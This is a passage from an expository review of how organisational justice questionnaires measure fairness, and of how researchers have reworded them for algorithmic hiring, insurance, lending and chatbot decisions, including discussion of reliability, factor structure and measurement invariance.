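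The counterproductive behaviour result is the most persuasive because supervisors rated the behaviour. With both kinds of item in the analysis, the coefficient was 0.37 for broken rules and −0.03 for followed rules. An employee who tends to agree with negative statements would report more rudeness and more hostility, which could create a link between the two, but this tendency cannot explain a supervisor's ratings.

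### How negative wording changes an item

A researcher can reverse a positive item by adding "not" or by replacing a word with its opposite. "Not polite" covers both coldness and insults, while "rude" covers only insults. Colquitt and colleagues chose opposites because they wanted to measure the presence of injustice rather than the absence of justice.

Exact opposites are hard to find. One of their pairs has an item on whether outcomes are "appropriate" for the work and another on whether they are "insufficient" for it. An overpaid employee like Ben could say no to both. In another pair, the opposite of being able to appeal a decision is that the decision is "set in stone", but a manager can reverse a decision without a formal appeal.

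They recommend reversing the scores on the violation items and averaging them with the others, which treats justice and injustice as opposite ends of a single dimension. On their seven-point scale, reversing means subtracting the answer from 8. Suppose a manager communicates only by form letter, and an employee gives 2 for politeness and 1 for rudeness. The rudeness score reverses to 7, so the average is 4.5. Another manager is charming on most days and insulting on others, and gets 5 for politeness and 4 for rudeness. The rudeness score stays at 4 when reversed, so the average is again 4.5, though few people would call the two managers equally fair.

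Colquitt and colleagues defend a single continuum from following a rule to breaking it because one decision can hardly be both accurate and inaccurate. This is reasonable for one decision, but their questions cover a supervisor's conduct over pay, rewards, evaluations and promotions, and a supervisor can be accurate about pay and inaccurate about promotions.

In a factor analysis, a model with separate factors for justice and injustice fitted better than one with a single overall factor, but this is weak evidence that the two differ. The researchers had expected this result either way, because positively and negatively worded items tend to form separate factors even when their content is the same.

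### Liking the outcome

A promotion panel can follow every rule and still disappoint most candidates, so surveys need to measure outcome favourability, distributive justice and outcome satisfaction (how pleased the person is with the result) separately. Someone who gets a 6% rise after expecting 10% has a favourable outcome but may be dissatisfied, and she may still think the rise is fair once she learns that everyone got 6%.

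Colquitt distinguishes perceived fairness from both favourability and satisfaction, citing a 2003 review by Skitka, Winquist and Hutchinson among other evidence. Fairness, favourability and satisfaction still influence one another, since people tend to rate a procedure more highly when it has favoured them.

A researcher who leaves out favourability can therefore mistake it for an effect of rules. Suppose ratings of rule-following and ratings of fairness correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.60 with how well the person did. The correlation that remains after allowing for favourability is

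(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) ≈ 0.22

Less than half of the original correlation is left after this correction. The correction is right if promoted candidates just look back on everything more kindly. It removes too much if following the rules led to the good result, as when the panel fixed an error in someone's file and then promoted her.

Satisfaction is a worse control than favourability. People are often dissatisfied because they think a decision is unfair, so controlling for satisfaction would remove some of the effect under study. Researchers can sometimes measure favourability without asking anyone, for example by taking the size of a pay rise from company records. They can also assign good and bad results at random, as studies of algorithmic decisions often do.

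Procedures also matter less to people who did well. *High procedural fairness* reports that this pattern had appeared in more than 40 other studies. A firm that surveyed only the people it promoted could wrongly conclude that its procedures made little difference.

### One question or several

Journals in management and organisational psychology all but require scales with several items, according to Paul Spector, a psychologist who wrote a guide to building them. The case for a single question is mostly practical. It takes a few seconds, so people are less likely to abandon the survey, and a firm can repeat it every month. *Normalizing the Use of Single-Item Measures* (Matthews, Pineault and Hong, 2022) tested single items for 91 constructs in organisational research and found that 71.4% of them strongly or very strongly matched the construct's definition.

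The case against single-item scales depends on how varied the construct is. *A caveat on using single-item versus multiple-item scales* examined measures of people's belief that the world is just. It gives qualified support to single items for constructs whose parts are much alike, but not for relatively complex ones.

Figures from the justice scales bear this out. If items are about equally good, the reliability of one of them is roughly the average correlation between them, which the formula for alpha gives in reverse:

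r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

The three overall fairness items in the 2015 study had an alpha of 0.97, which implies a reliability of 0.92 for a single item. That is probably too high, because the three are near paraphrases and anyone who misunderstood one would misunderstand them all. The same calculation for the seven procedural items gives a single-item reliability of 0.69 in that study and only 0.34 in Colquitt's original student sample. If a construct's true correlation with commitment were 0.50 and commitment were measured perfectly, an item with a reliability of 0.92 would show a correlation of about 0.48, and one with a reliability of 0.34 would show about 0.29.

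A single question can measure overall fairness reasonably well, but it is a poor substitute for the procedural scale. Asking whether the procedures were consistent leaves out voice, bias and appeals. The broader question "Were the procedures fair?" covers all of these, but it measures a judgement of fairness rather than whether the procedures followed fair rules.

### Choosing a measure

| | What the researcher learns | What the researcher loses |
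|---|---|---|
| 20 rule items | Which rules people think the organisation followed, and which dimension is weakest | People's overall verdict, and their views on any rule missing from the list, such as need |
| Three or four global items | How fair people think a decision or supervisor is, using their own standards, with a check on reliability | The reasons for a low score |
| One global question | Much the same verdict, at so little cost that almost any survey can include it | The reasons, and any check on reliability unless people answer it twice |

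A firm that has just finished a round of promotions needs only one global question to compare its departments. If one department scores badly, the rule items can help explain why. The firm might learn that candidates there thought the criteria were consistent but were never told why they had failed, which is easier to fix than a biased panel. If the firm is concerned about abuse, the eight interpersonal items from the 2015 study, half of them about rudeness and insults, would be more useful than the full set of 20.

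A survey that asks about both specific rules and overall fairness should probably ask about overall fairness first. Someone who has just answered 20 questions about consistency, appeals and explanations is likely to have those rules in mind when judging overall fairness, which may make the two measures agree more closely than they otherwise would.

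## How have the questions been rewritten for algorithms?

Colquitt's 20 items suit decisions that people make. The nine interpersonal and informational items are about a particular person. Some of the procedural items also depend on another person, because an employee can only express her views if someone listens and can only appeal if someone has the power to change the result.

Suppose the accountant's firm buys software that scores candidates for promotion from their appraisals, qualifications and years of service. The panel promotes whoever has the highest score, and the accountant learns the result from an automatic email. If a researcher then asks her "Has (he/she) treated you with dignity?", she may not know who the question is about.

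### Who is the decision-maker?

The software calculated the score, but its maker chose the factors and the data behind it. The firm chose to use it for promotions, supplied the records, wrote the email and decided whether candidates could appeal. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) treat both developers and the institutions that use their systems as responsible actors in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, an early-stage framework for studying how people judge algorithmic systems. They expect people's trust in either to influence how fair a system seems.

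Some items fit one of these parties much better than another. Suppose two colleagues both believe that the software scores everyone in the same way but the firm ignores the scores when that helps a favourite, and that the software can't hear an appeal but the personnel office will. One answers about the software and gives 5 for consistency and 1 for appeals. The other answers about the firm and gives 2 and 4. Their answers differ by three points on each item even though they hold the same beliefs, and both colleagues average 3.

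Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that confusion also arises because people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong or incomplete. For example, the accountant might imagine that the software reads her emails and give it a lower rating for that. This is still a hypothesis, which the researchers plan to explore by interviewing people such as applicants, caseworkers and developers.

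In 2001 Colquitt suggested comparing justice that comes from systems with justice that comes from people. "Systems" then meant things like company rules and promotion policies. Software blurs the comparison because it applies a fixed procedure, as a policy does, but can also replace the judgement of the person who used to apply the policy.

Many researchers avoid the problem by writing items about a process. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), an experiment on a hiring algorithm, measured perceived fairness with six items about "the process described" and the organisation using it. The items cover whether the process is fair in general, fair to job-seekers and fair to the employer, whether its decisions will be fair, whether it will lead to great hiring decisions, and whether it will make mistakes. The six items had an alpha of 0.91, but their average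 combines fairness to the employer with fairness to job-seekers, which may differ.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) goes further by asking about a whole area of decision-making. Participants rated whether hiring or bail decisions in their country are consistent, free of bias, accurately informed and ethical. Two more items covered whether the decisions treat job candidates or defendants with respect and consider their dignity. Participants then answered again while imagining that their country had adopted the algorithm, so "are free of bias" became "would be free of bias".

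Using nearly identical items twice lets the before and after answers be compared directly, and respondents don't have to rate how polite a computer is. However, most people have never had a bail hearing, so their answers probably reflect the courts' reputation more than personal experience.

The third option is to name the organisation. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) defines interactional fairness as how an organisation treats its employees. Under this definition, the accountant can rate her treatment whether or not a human spoke to her, since the firm is responsible for the email.

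By contrast, *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* leaves out interactional justice because its participants never dealt with a recruiter. But a curt automatic rejection is also a form of treatment, even with no recruiter involved, and applicants who get one may blame the company for it.

### An early questionnaire about computer decisions

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) was among the first studies to adapt justice items to algorithmic decisions. The European Union's new data protection law gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, and the researchers wanted to know if explanations would help people judge whether such decisions were just. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39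 studies, used the 2018 paper as one of three starting points for its search because so many other papers had cited it.

Binns and colleagues wrote short cases in which a computer system decided against someone. In one, Sarah is 35, has driven for 17 years and has had one accident, which was not her fault. She exceeds the speed limit about once every two months and does a fifth of her driving at night. Her insurer's system refuses her its cheapest premium. Participants read the case and marked their agreement, on a five-point scale, with five statements:

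1. "I agree with the decision."
2. "I understand the process by which the decision was made."
3. "The factors considered in the decision were appropriate."
4. "The decision-making process was fair."
5. "The individual deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour."

The second statement measures informational justice, the third and fourth measure procedural justice, and the fifth measures distributive justice. The first doesn't measure justice. In early tests, people tended to use the justice statements to say whether they agreed with the decision, so the researchers added a separate statement for that at the start.

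This was a sensible precaution, but someone who has just marked "strongly disagree" for the decision may carry the same mood into the next four answers. The researchers could have used the agreement answers to estimate how much of the overlap among the others came from that mood, but they reported simple correlations.

The explanations that came with the cases were of four kinds, each based on a technique for explaining the output of a computer model:

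- **Input influence** lists the factors in the decision and how strongly each counted for or against the person.
- **Sensitivity** gives the change in each factor that would have led to a different result.
- **Case-based** describes a similar person from the past. Sarah learns about Claire, a customer with much the same age and driving habits, who had an accident the following year.
- **Demographic** gives statistics for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

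The researchers used these materials in three studies. In the first, 19 people came to a laboratory in a small British city and talked through 15 cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. In the second, 325 people online each read 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or all with none. This study left out the flight cases because almost everyone in the laboratory had thought them very unfair, so an explanation was unlikely to make much difference. In the third, 65 people saw four lenders or four insurers turn down the same individual, each with a different style of explanation.

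### What the five statements measured

The justice statements were correlated as follows in the study of 325 people:

| | Deserved outcome | Appropriate factors | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair process | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Deserved outcome | | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Appropriate factors | | | 0.40 |

Binns and colleagues had expected four of these links. They had not expected understanding to correlate with seeing the factors as appropriate or the outcome as deserved, since fully understanding a decision may be what leads someone to object to it. But all six correlations were positive. Understanding a decision may make it seem more reasonable, or people who disliked a decision may have given low ratings on every question, including the one about their own understanding.

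The researchers concluded that the dimensions relate to each other in largely the same way for algorithmic decisions as for human ones. They compared their correlation of 0.69 between procedural and distributive justice with the 0.48 in the 2001 review by Colquitt and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from the wording. "The decision-making process was fair" is an overall judgement, whereas the statement on appropriate factors is more like an item about a specific rule of fairness. The correlation between that statement and a deserved outcome was 0.51, much closer to 0.48.

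The statements also leave gaps, even for procedural justice, which has two statements. A process can use appropriate factors and still be inconsistent, rely on false records or leave no room for appeal, and respondents could report these problems only through the general statement on fairness.

The style of explanation made little difference when people saw only one style. In the study of 325 people, ratings of how fair the process was differed by style only for loans, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The researchers tested several statements in four settings, so a result this close to the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be chance. Ratings of the factors differed more clearly (p = 0.001).

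When people compared four explanation styles for the same person, the differences were larger. Style affected ratings of the factors and the process for both loans and insurance, and ratings of whether the outcome was deserved for loans. Case-based explanations were rated worst, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. The laboratory interviews suggest this was because participants did not accept one person's failure as proof that a similar person would fail. They liked hearing that the applicant would have got the loan with £2,000 more income, because that gave him something he could act on.

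The two results are compatible, because people who see the same style 12 times may stop noticing it and respond to the details of each case instead. Most real applicants get one explanation for one decision, so the study of 325 is the better guide to them, though someone who tries several lenders may well compare explanations. Both studies used only invented rejections of other people, so neither shows how applicants react to explanations of decisions about themselves.

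### Where voice and respect went

None of the five statements covers voice or respect. Binns and colleagues explain that they tried some of Colquitt's questions, "particularly those relating to interactional justice", but people found them hard to interpret. They give the example "Have you been able to express your views and feelings during those procedures?"

But Colquitt lists this question under procedural justice, because it measures process control. The misclassification would lead a reader to conclude that the questionnaire omits interactional justice and measures procedural justice as usual. In fact, the procedural part no longer covers process control, the element with the longest experimental history. A system that allowed nobody to say anything could receive the top score on all five statements.

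The researchers attributed the difficulty to the questions being too specific to humans and the cases being hypothetical. The hypothetical cases better explain the difficulty with the question about views and feelings. A participant reading about Sarah has not taken part in the procedure, and would have had the same trouble if a human underwriter had set the premium. Real applicants can say whether an online form had a box for explaining a gap in their employment, or whether they could ask for a person to look at their case.

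The laboratory participants raised both missing subjects unprompted. One complained that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation". Another called the computer "rude", and a third remarked sarcastically that being turned down for promotion by a machine must make an employee feel valued. The 390 people in the online studies had no way to record such complaints through the five statements. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that interactional justice may be worth measuring even when no human communicates the decision.

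Even the statements they kept could be read in more than one way. One participant found the last two hard to answer because "you can't really make a judgement about a computer" that does what someone told it to do. Another said that a man deserved his result by the standards of the computer model, but that a court would want to know more about his circumstances. So "the process was fair" may mean that the computer applied its rules properly, or that the person ought to be judged in this way. Someone who strongly objects to scoring people by computer could truthfully agree with the statement in the first sense but not in the second.

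### The route through recruitment

Recruitment researchers had an easier starting point, because employers were using written tests long before they used algorithms. In 1993 Stephen Gilliland, a management scholar, adapted organisational justice to hiring and proposed ten procedural rules. Four require the selection method to relate to the job, let candidates show what they can do, work the same way for everyone and allow reconsideration. Three concern information: feedback, an explanation of the process, and honesty. The other three concern treatment: the manner of the people running the process, two-way communication, and whether the questions are proper.

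Bauer and colleagues (2001), in *Applicant reactions to selection*, turned Gilliland's rules into the Selection Procedural Justice Scale. They developed it in five phases. In the fourth, they checked whether it was related to the measures it should be related to and distinct from the others. In the fifth, they tested the items on two student samples, which included people who had received good results and people who had received bad ones. The scale distinguished between the rules.

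Many of the scale's items refer to a test and need no human decision-maker. For example, "I could really show my skills and abilities through this test" applies equally well to computer-marked and paper tests. Binns and colleagues left out the scale's items on reconsideration, meaning the chance to challenge a result and review the scores.

The chance to perform resembles voice but is narrower. An accountant could show in a test that she is good at auditing and still have no opportunity to tell anyone that a manager who had never met her wrote her last appraisal. Gilliland's scheme puts that complaint under two-way communication. A researcher who keeps only the items on job-relatedness and the chance to perform, because they are easiest to apply to software, will not measure whether people can raise such complaints.

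Acikgoz, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Justice perceptions of artificial intelligence in selection*, applied the scale to hiring by AI and found that applicants thought AI interviews less fair than face-to-face ones. In *The procedural and interpersonal justice of automated application and resume screening* (Noble, Foster and Craig, 2021), 360 online workers each read one of six descriptions of a job application and rated the process on eight of the hiring dimensions. Unlike a single fairness score, separate ratings can show which rule people think automated screening breaks.

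The scale suits CV screening less well than testing. The applicant has not taken a test, so "this test" must become "this process" or "the screening". Whether she could "show her skills" depends on how much a CV can show, a limit that also applies when a recruiter reads it.

*Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Selection Tools* used the scale for three kinds of decision-maker: a human, an algorithm, and the two combined. Each of the 194 American job-seekers read about one of them, at either the first or the last stage of hiring. Because the scale covers the process, the same items can be used for all three groups. When the two are combined, however, an applicant who thinks the process was cold cannot indicate whether she means the algorithm's ranking or the manager who acted on it.

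### Item by item

The table sets some of Colquitt's items beside the nearest equivalents in published questionnaires. Researchers did not always derive their wording from the Colquitt item shown.

| Colquitt's item | Difficulty when software decides | Wording or subject used instead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have you been able to express your views and feelings during those procedures?" | The software may accept only a form or a CV | "I could really show my skills and abilities through this test" | Bauer and colleagues |
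| Whether the person could appeal the outcome | Software cannot hear an appeal unless someone provides for one | The chance to challenge the result and review the scores | Bauer and colleagues |
| "Have those procedures been free of bias?" | Bias could mean favouritism, skewed data or unequal results between groups | Hiring decisions in my country "would be free of bias" | *Laypeople's Attitudes* |
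| "Have those procedures been based on accurate information?" | The data can be correct but have no bearing on the decision | "The factors considered in the decision were appropriate" | Binns and colleagues |
| "Is your (outcome) justified, given your performance?" | The software may be predicting future behaviour instead of rewarding past work | "The individual deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour" | Binns and colleagues |
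| "Has (he/she) treated you with dignity?" | There may be no person to rate | Whether hiring decisions consider the dignity of job candidates | *Laypeople's Attitudes* |
| "Has (he/she) explained the procedures thoroughly?" | The explanation may be a standard text that nobody wrote for this applicant | "I understand the process by which the decision was made" | Binns and colleagues |

The last row replaces a question about the explanation with one about the respondent's understanding. People can understand a decision without an explanation. One laboratory participant, for example, accepted a young man's high premium because young men have more accidents. People can also fail to follow a long, honest explanation. In Colquitt's terms, the first person has received no informational justice and the second plenty, but their answers to Binns and colleagues' statement would suggest the opposite.

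The row on desert also adds "circumstances" to what the person did. This suits insurance and lending, where a company may charge people more because of their age or address. But equity theory ties fair outcomes to contributions, and several participants thought it unfair to hold people's gender or birthplace against them. Someone who thinks Sarah's speeding deserves a higher premium, but objects to judging her by her circumstances, has to cover both views in one answer.

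*Laypeople's Attitudes* stays closer to Colquitt's wording but keeps only four of the seven procedural items. It drops the items on expressing views, influencing the result and appealing, which had the lowest loadings in the Spanish study. The other four had an alpha of 0.91, which implies an average correlation of 0.72, about twice the 0.34 among Colquitt's students. Dropping the three items may partly explain the higher correlation, but people probably also don't distinguish much between the items when judging their country's employers or courts. The scale is narrower, so the high alpha does not show that it is better.

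### Old names with new meanings

Some researchers have kept the names of the dimensions but changed what they cover. Starke and colleagues write that a system achieves interpersonal fairness when it avoids using protected data, such as race or gender, and respects people's right to privacy. They cite Greenberg's 1993 chapter for this, but Greenberg meant politeness, dignity and respect.

The two meanings are connected, because a system that infers from a woman's shopping records whether she plans to have children resembles a recruiter who breaks Bies and Moag's propriety rule by asking her. But most of the original meaning has been lost, and the new meaning used to belong to procedural justice, under Leventhal's rules on bias suppression and ethicality.

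This change in definition can reverse a comparison. Suppose one company's software uses no protected data, but its rejection letters open with "Dear Candidate 4417" and advise people to be more realistic. Another company's software uses marital status, but a recruiter rings every unsuccessful applicant, apologises for the delay and thanks them for their time. The second company has much better interpersonal justice on Greenberg's definition, while the first does on the definition in Starke and colleagues' review. A researcher who combined results from both kinds of study would be averaging opinions about how politely applicants were treated with opinions about which data the software used.

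The definition of procedural fairness has narrowed in a similar way. Starke and colleagues found that some computer science studies define it by which factors a system uses, particularly sensitive ones, while social scientists also include consistency and the possibility of reversing a decision. A study using the narrower definition could report that people find a bail algorithm procedurally fair because it ignores race, without examining whether a defendant could correct a mistake in his record.

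Distributive justice has moved from individuals towards groups. Lindermayr and colleagues see an affinity between it and demographic parity, a formal fairness metric computed from a system's outputs. Demographic parity requires a system to select each group at the same rate. If the accountant's firm promotes 10% of its women and 10% of its men, the firm meets this requirement. The accountant may still think her own work deserved a promotion, which is the kind of judgement Colquitt's distributive items measure.

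Papers sometimes deal with a type of fairness without naming it. Robert and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on designing fair AI for organisations and classed 18 as dealing with distributive fairness, but only five used the term. Papers can also use a term without addressing the idea behind it, so comparing studies requires reading their items and definitions.

### Questionnaires from 2025 and 2026

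Recent research has spread from decisions about jobs and loans to systems that people use every day, and the wording of the questions has changed with it. Hiring studies still focus on the organisation. Babaee and Shank (2025), in *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring*, measured procedural justice and trust as mediators between a company's use of AI and applicants' wish to work there, so applicants' reactions to the software count as reactions to the employer.

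A chatbot may make no such decision. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed university students in Bangladesh about AI assistants, ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising and educational recommendations. Their bilingual questionnaire presents a realistic scenario for each and covers the kind of error, the risk involved, the user's identity, and how much transparency, customisation and control people expect.

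Colquitt's distributive items would be awkward here, since an assistant's answer is not a reward for the user's performance. Fairness is more likely to depend on a comparison with other users, which those items leave out. Suppose an assistant gives good medical advice in English and poor advice in Bengali. A student who asks in Bengali might find each answer polite, prompt and clear, and think the assistant unfair only after seeing a friend's answers in English.

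Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, studied a case where the people affected may not know an algorithm is involved. Kiva, an American non-profit, lets members of the public lend small sums to borrowers around the world, and its software recommends loans to lenders. A borrower whose loan rarely appears in the recommendations cannot tell whether the software is consistent.

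The researchers ran three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments, who drew on their knowledge of borrowers, lenders and local partners. The workshops produced measures intended for a dashboard that monitors the system over time, rather than items for a survey. The researchers also define interactional justice as whether people "were treated and represented fairly". At Kiva, representation could include how the website tells a borrower's story, which can affect whether the borrower gets a loan.

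Such indicators can reveal problems that borrowers would never notice, but they do not measure perceived justice in the usual sense, because employees chose them on borrowers' behalf and may not know what a borrower would find disrespectful.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment to address the old dispute between the instrumental and relational models. In such experiments, people typically compare imaginary options that differ in several features, and the researcher works out from their choices how much each feature matters. Respondents might choose between a hiring process with a human review and one with a faster answer, instead of saying whether a computer was polite. This method can show how much job seekers care about having an appeal, but a company would still need survey items to find out whether its own applicants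 think they have one.

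## Do the rewritten scales still measure separate dimensions?

Very few researchers who reworded justice scales for algorithms have run a new factor analysis to check whether the answers still fall into four groups.

### How studies have measured fairness

Starke and colleagues reviewed 39 studies from a literature search up to March 2021. Seven used a single question, such as "how fair did you perceive the decision?" Sixteen adapted a scale written for decisions made by humans. Three inferred fairness from which algorithm people preferred, and one defined a fair distribution in advance and asked whether participants approved of it. None used a validated multidimensional scale designed for algorithmic decisions, and Starke and colleagues concluded that no such scale existed.

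Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, re-examined 43 studies from the journal version of the same review. Of these, 19 used single items and 15 reused or adapted earlier questionnaires, 12 of which drew on organisational justice research. Only one of the 43 had even partly validated its questionnaire.

The two counts of single-item studies, 7 and 19, differ by 12, which four extra studies cannot explain. The two teams probably used different rules for borderline cases. Binns and colleagues, for example, used several statements but analysed each one separately, so their study could be classed as single-item or multi-item. On either count, many of these studies cannot help settle whether the dimensions are separate, because a single question has no structure to test.

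### Ten items about chatbots

Tolsdorf and colleagues needed a fairness scale for a planned study of AI chatbots. Finding no validated one, they adapted the items that Colquitt and Rodell had published in 2015 and tried them out on 122 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. In the table, the items are grouped by the dimension that each most resembles:

| Dimension | Subject of the chatbot items |
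|---|---|
| Procedural | Outcomes are neutral and unbiased; rest on accurate information; take account of many people's concerns; uphold ethical standards |
| Distributive | Outcomes are just; outcomes are fair |
| Interpersonal | Outcomes are polite and respectful; contain no improper remarks |
| Informational | Explanations about outcomes are honest; explanations are thorough |

Tolsdorf and colleagues found that a single factor described the answers adequately. Only two of the 45 pairs of items had low correlations. They could not recover the original dimensions and concluded that separate scores for them would not be meaningful. They suspect that other studies that adapted the same scale have this problem too.

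If they are right, a company could use the average of the ten items as a rough measure of how fair people think chatbots are. But a low score on the last two items would not show that the company should improve its explanations, because those items would mostly measure the same general opinion as the other eight.

### Why did only one factor appear?

The wording probably explains part of the result. Eight of the ten items begin with "Outcomes generated by AI chatbots", and the other two ask about explanations of those outcomes. Colquitt's procedural items ask how someone reached a decision, whereas the rewritten ones ask whether the outcome is unbiased and accurate. None covers consistency, voice or appeals. Colquitt and Rodell also treat "just" and "fair" as overall judgements, so items using those words should correlate with every dimension. The rewording therefore removed much of the separation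 between the dimensions.

Another problem is that chatbots usually don't allocate anything. Colquitt's students judged a particular grade and a particular instructor, and could remember an unfair mark from a polite teacher. The pilot asked about AI chatbots in general, so participants had to sum up many conversations, possibly with several products, and had no decision to compare with how they were treated. In their framework, Lindermayr and colleagues similarly distinguish judging one decision from judging a system as a whole.

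The small sample probably does not explain the result alone. With 122 people, a true correlation of 0.50 will usually be measured as between 0.35 and 0.62, and one of 0.70 as between 0.60 and 0.78. If items within a dimension correlated at about 0.70 and items from different dimensions at about 0.50, the difference should have been visible. The study could easily have missed a smaller difference, particularly as three of the dimensions had only two items each.

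The other questionnaires in the pilot also give some reason to suspect a problem with the sample. Tolsdorf and colleagues discarded a validated scale of AI literacy after it performed badly, with low correlations in 47 of its 66 pairs of items. A validated scale of trust in computers produced three factors instead of its original four. Tolsdorf and colleagues think those scales are at fault, and they may be right, but an unusual or inattentive group of respondents could have disrupted all three questionnaires.

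The statistical method can also hide dimensions. Tolsdorf and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis, including parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a factor from random data would. In the most common version, the factor must account for more than one item's worth. Suppose the ten items really measured the four dimensions in the table, with correlations of 0.70 between items in the same dimension and 0.50 between items in different ones. The dimensions would then correlate at 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71, much like procedural and informational justice among Colquitt's car-parts workers. The first factor would account for 5.9 items' worth of variation and the second for only 0.9, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor, however many people had answered.

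Tolsdorf and colleagues also tried the original dimensions directly, so parallel analysis cannot be the whole explanation. But unlike Colquitt, they did not report a confirmatory comparison of one factor with four, and a one-factor model can be adequate even when a four-factor model would be better.

The remaining possibility is that the dimensions really do merge when people judge software. Lindermayr and colleagues give a reason to expect this, drawing on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people examine information carefully when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on superficial cues. Someone who knows little about how a chatbot works and has nothing at stake may form one quick impression and answer every item from it. That would produce a single factor, but because of the situation rather than software as such. The dimensions should separate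 again when the decision matters to people and they know something about how it was made.

### A hiring experiment in which the scores moved separately

In *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024) invited 801 people in Britain to apply to join a pool of well-paid market research participants. The applicants believed that the company was real. The researchers told them that either an employee or an algorithm would assess them, then accepted or rejected them at random.

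Some participants assessed by an algorithm received a short explanation of how it worked. Others dealt with a human-like version called Emily, which had a woman's photograph and used greetings and emojis. Everyone then answered adapted versions of Colquitt's four scales, whose alphas ranged from 0.86 to 0.97.

The researchers' regressions imply the following changes in the four scores, on a seven-point scale, compared with an algorithm that had neither feature:

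| Change | Distributive | Procedural | Interpersonal | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance instead of rejection | +3.09 | +1.37 | +1.28 | +0.97 |
| Human-like design, after a rejection | −0.07 | −0.25 | +0.84 | +0.36 |
| Explanation, after a rejection | +0.04 | +0.21 | +0.24 | +0.48 |

These figures are hard to explain by a single underlying opinion. Such an opinion could affect the four scores to different degrees, but always in the same proportions. Acceptance raised the distributive score about 2.4 times as much as the interpersonal score. The human-like design raised the interpersonal score by 0.84, so if both scores reflected one opinion, the distributive score should have risen by about 2 points. The design had almost no effect on the distributive score.

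The experiment separates some dimensions better than others. Distributive and interpersonal justice are clearly distinct. The human-like design raised informational justice and lowered procedural justice, although the fall was only marginally significant. The evidence for separating interpersonal from informational justice is weaker. The human-like design raised both, and the explanation's effect on informational justice was significant but not much larger than its effect on interpersonal justice.

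Starke and colleagues describe a survey on university admissions by Marcinkowski and colleagues that also supports separating outcomes from procedures. Students who thought an algorithmic admissions process was unfair were more likely to say they would leave the university, while their view of the outcomes affected the university's reputation. Views of procedures and outcomes also predicted different reactions in Folger and Konovsky's survey about pay rises.

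Ochmann and colleagues went further and concluded that the four dimensions suit algorithms as well as they suit people. They tested this by predicting applicants' attitude to the company from the four scores. All four scores contributed to the prediction, and no score's contribution differed significantly between human and algorithmic decision-makers.

Only 196 applicants had a human assessor, so the comparison with an algorithm is imprecise. The coefficient for procedural justice was 0.22 with a human assessor and 0.33 with an algorithm. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference could be between −0.09 and 0.31. At the upper end, procedural justice would matter more than twice as much when an algorithm decided. The comparison also depends on the scales working the same way for both kinds of decision-maker.

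### Measurement invariance

Researchers usually take three steps to check whether a scale has measurement invariance, meaning that it works the same way in two groups. They use a model in which each answer depends on the construct:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

An item's loading is how much the answer rises when the construct rises by one point. Its intercept sets the level of the answer, so people who feel equally well treated give lower marks to an item with a lower intercept.

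Suppose the accountant's firm rejects 400 candidates for promotion and sends them all the same courteous message. Half receive it from a manager and half from a program. The candidates then rate whether the sender was polite, treated them with dignity and treated them with respect.

The same items must belong to the same factors in both groups. This condition would fail if candidates took "respect" from a manager to mean courtesy, but "respect" from a program to mean respect for their privacy. In the program group, the respect item would then go with the procedural items on ethical conduct. The two interpersonal scores would measure different things, so comparing them would be pointless.

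The two groups must have the same loadings, meaning that a given improvement in treatment raises each answer by the same amount in both. Candidates might assume that every program sends standard pleasantries, so better treatment might raise their "respect" rating of a program by only half a point, but their rating of a manager by a full point. In the program group, interpersonal justice might then appear less strongly related to trust simply because one of its items responded less. Comparisons like the one by Ochmann and colleagues depend on equal loadings.

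**Same intercepts.** Candidates who feel equally well treated must give the same answers on average. Suppose both groups feel well treated, at a level that would normally earn a 4 out of 5, but many people think that a program cannot respect anyone and mark that item a point lower:

| Item | Manager | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Dignity | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Respect | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average score | 4.0 | 3.7 |

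The whole gap in average scores comes from one item that people read differently, so a researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly report that people find the program less fair.

To test for invariance, researchers fit the same factor model to both groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between the groups, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If the fit gets noticeably worse at any step (a common rule of thumb is a fall of more than 0.01 in the CFI), the scale fails that step. In the example, the scale would fail the last step. The researcher could then let the intercept for "respect" differ and compare the groups on the other two items, which show no gap.

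If people rated the program a point lower on all three items, the scale would still pass the test, and the model would treat the gap as a real difference in interpersonal justice. That could be correct, since people may find the same words less respectful when a program sends them. But they may also just rate machines more strictly, and the answers alone cannot show which explanation is true.

### Has anyone run this test?

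In *Organizational Justice in Arab Countries*, Gadelrab, Alkhadher and colleagues (2018) tested whether the four-factor structure was invariant across groups of employees, using answers from 2,914 public-sector employees in nine countries. Derby and Weinert, who surveyed staff at chiropractic colleges, object that studies comparing men with women, or union members with other employees, have assumed that differences in scores reflect differences in perceived justice.

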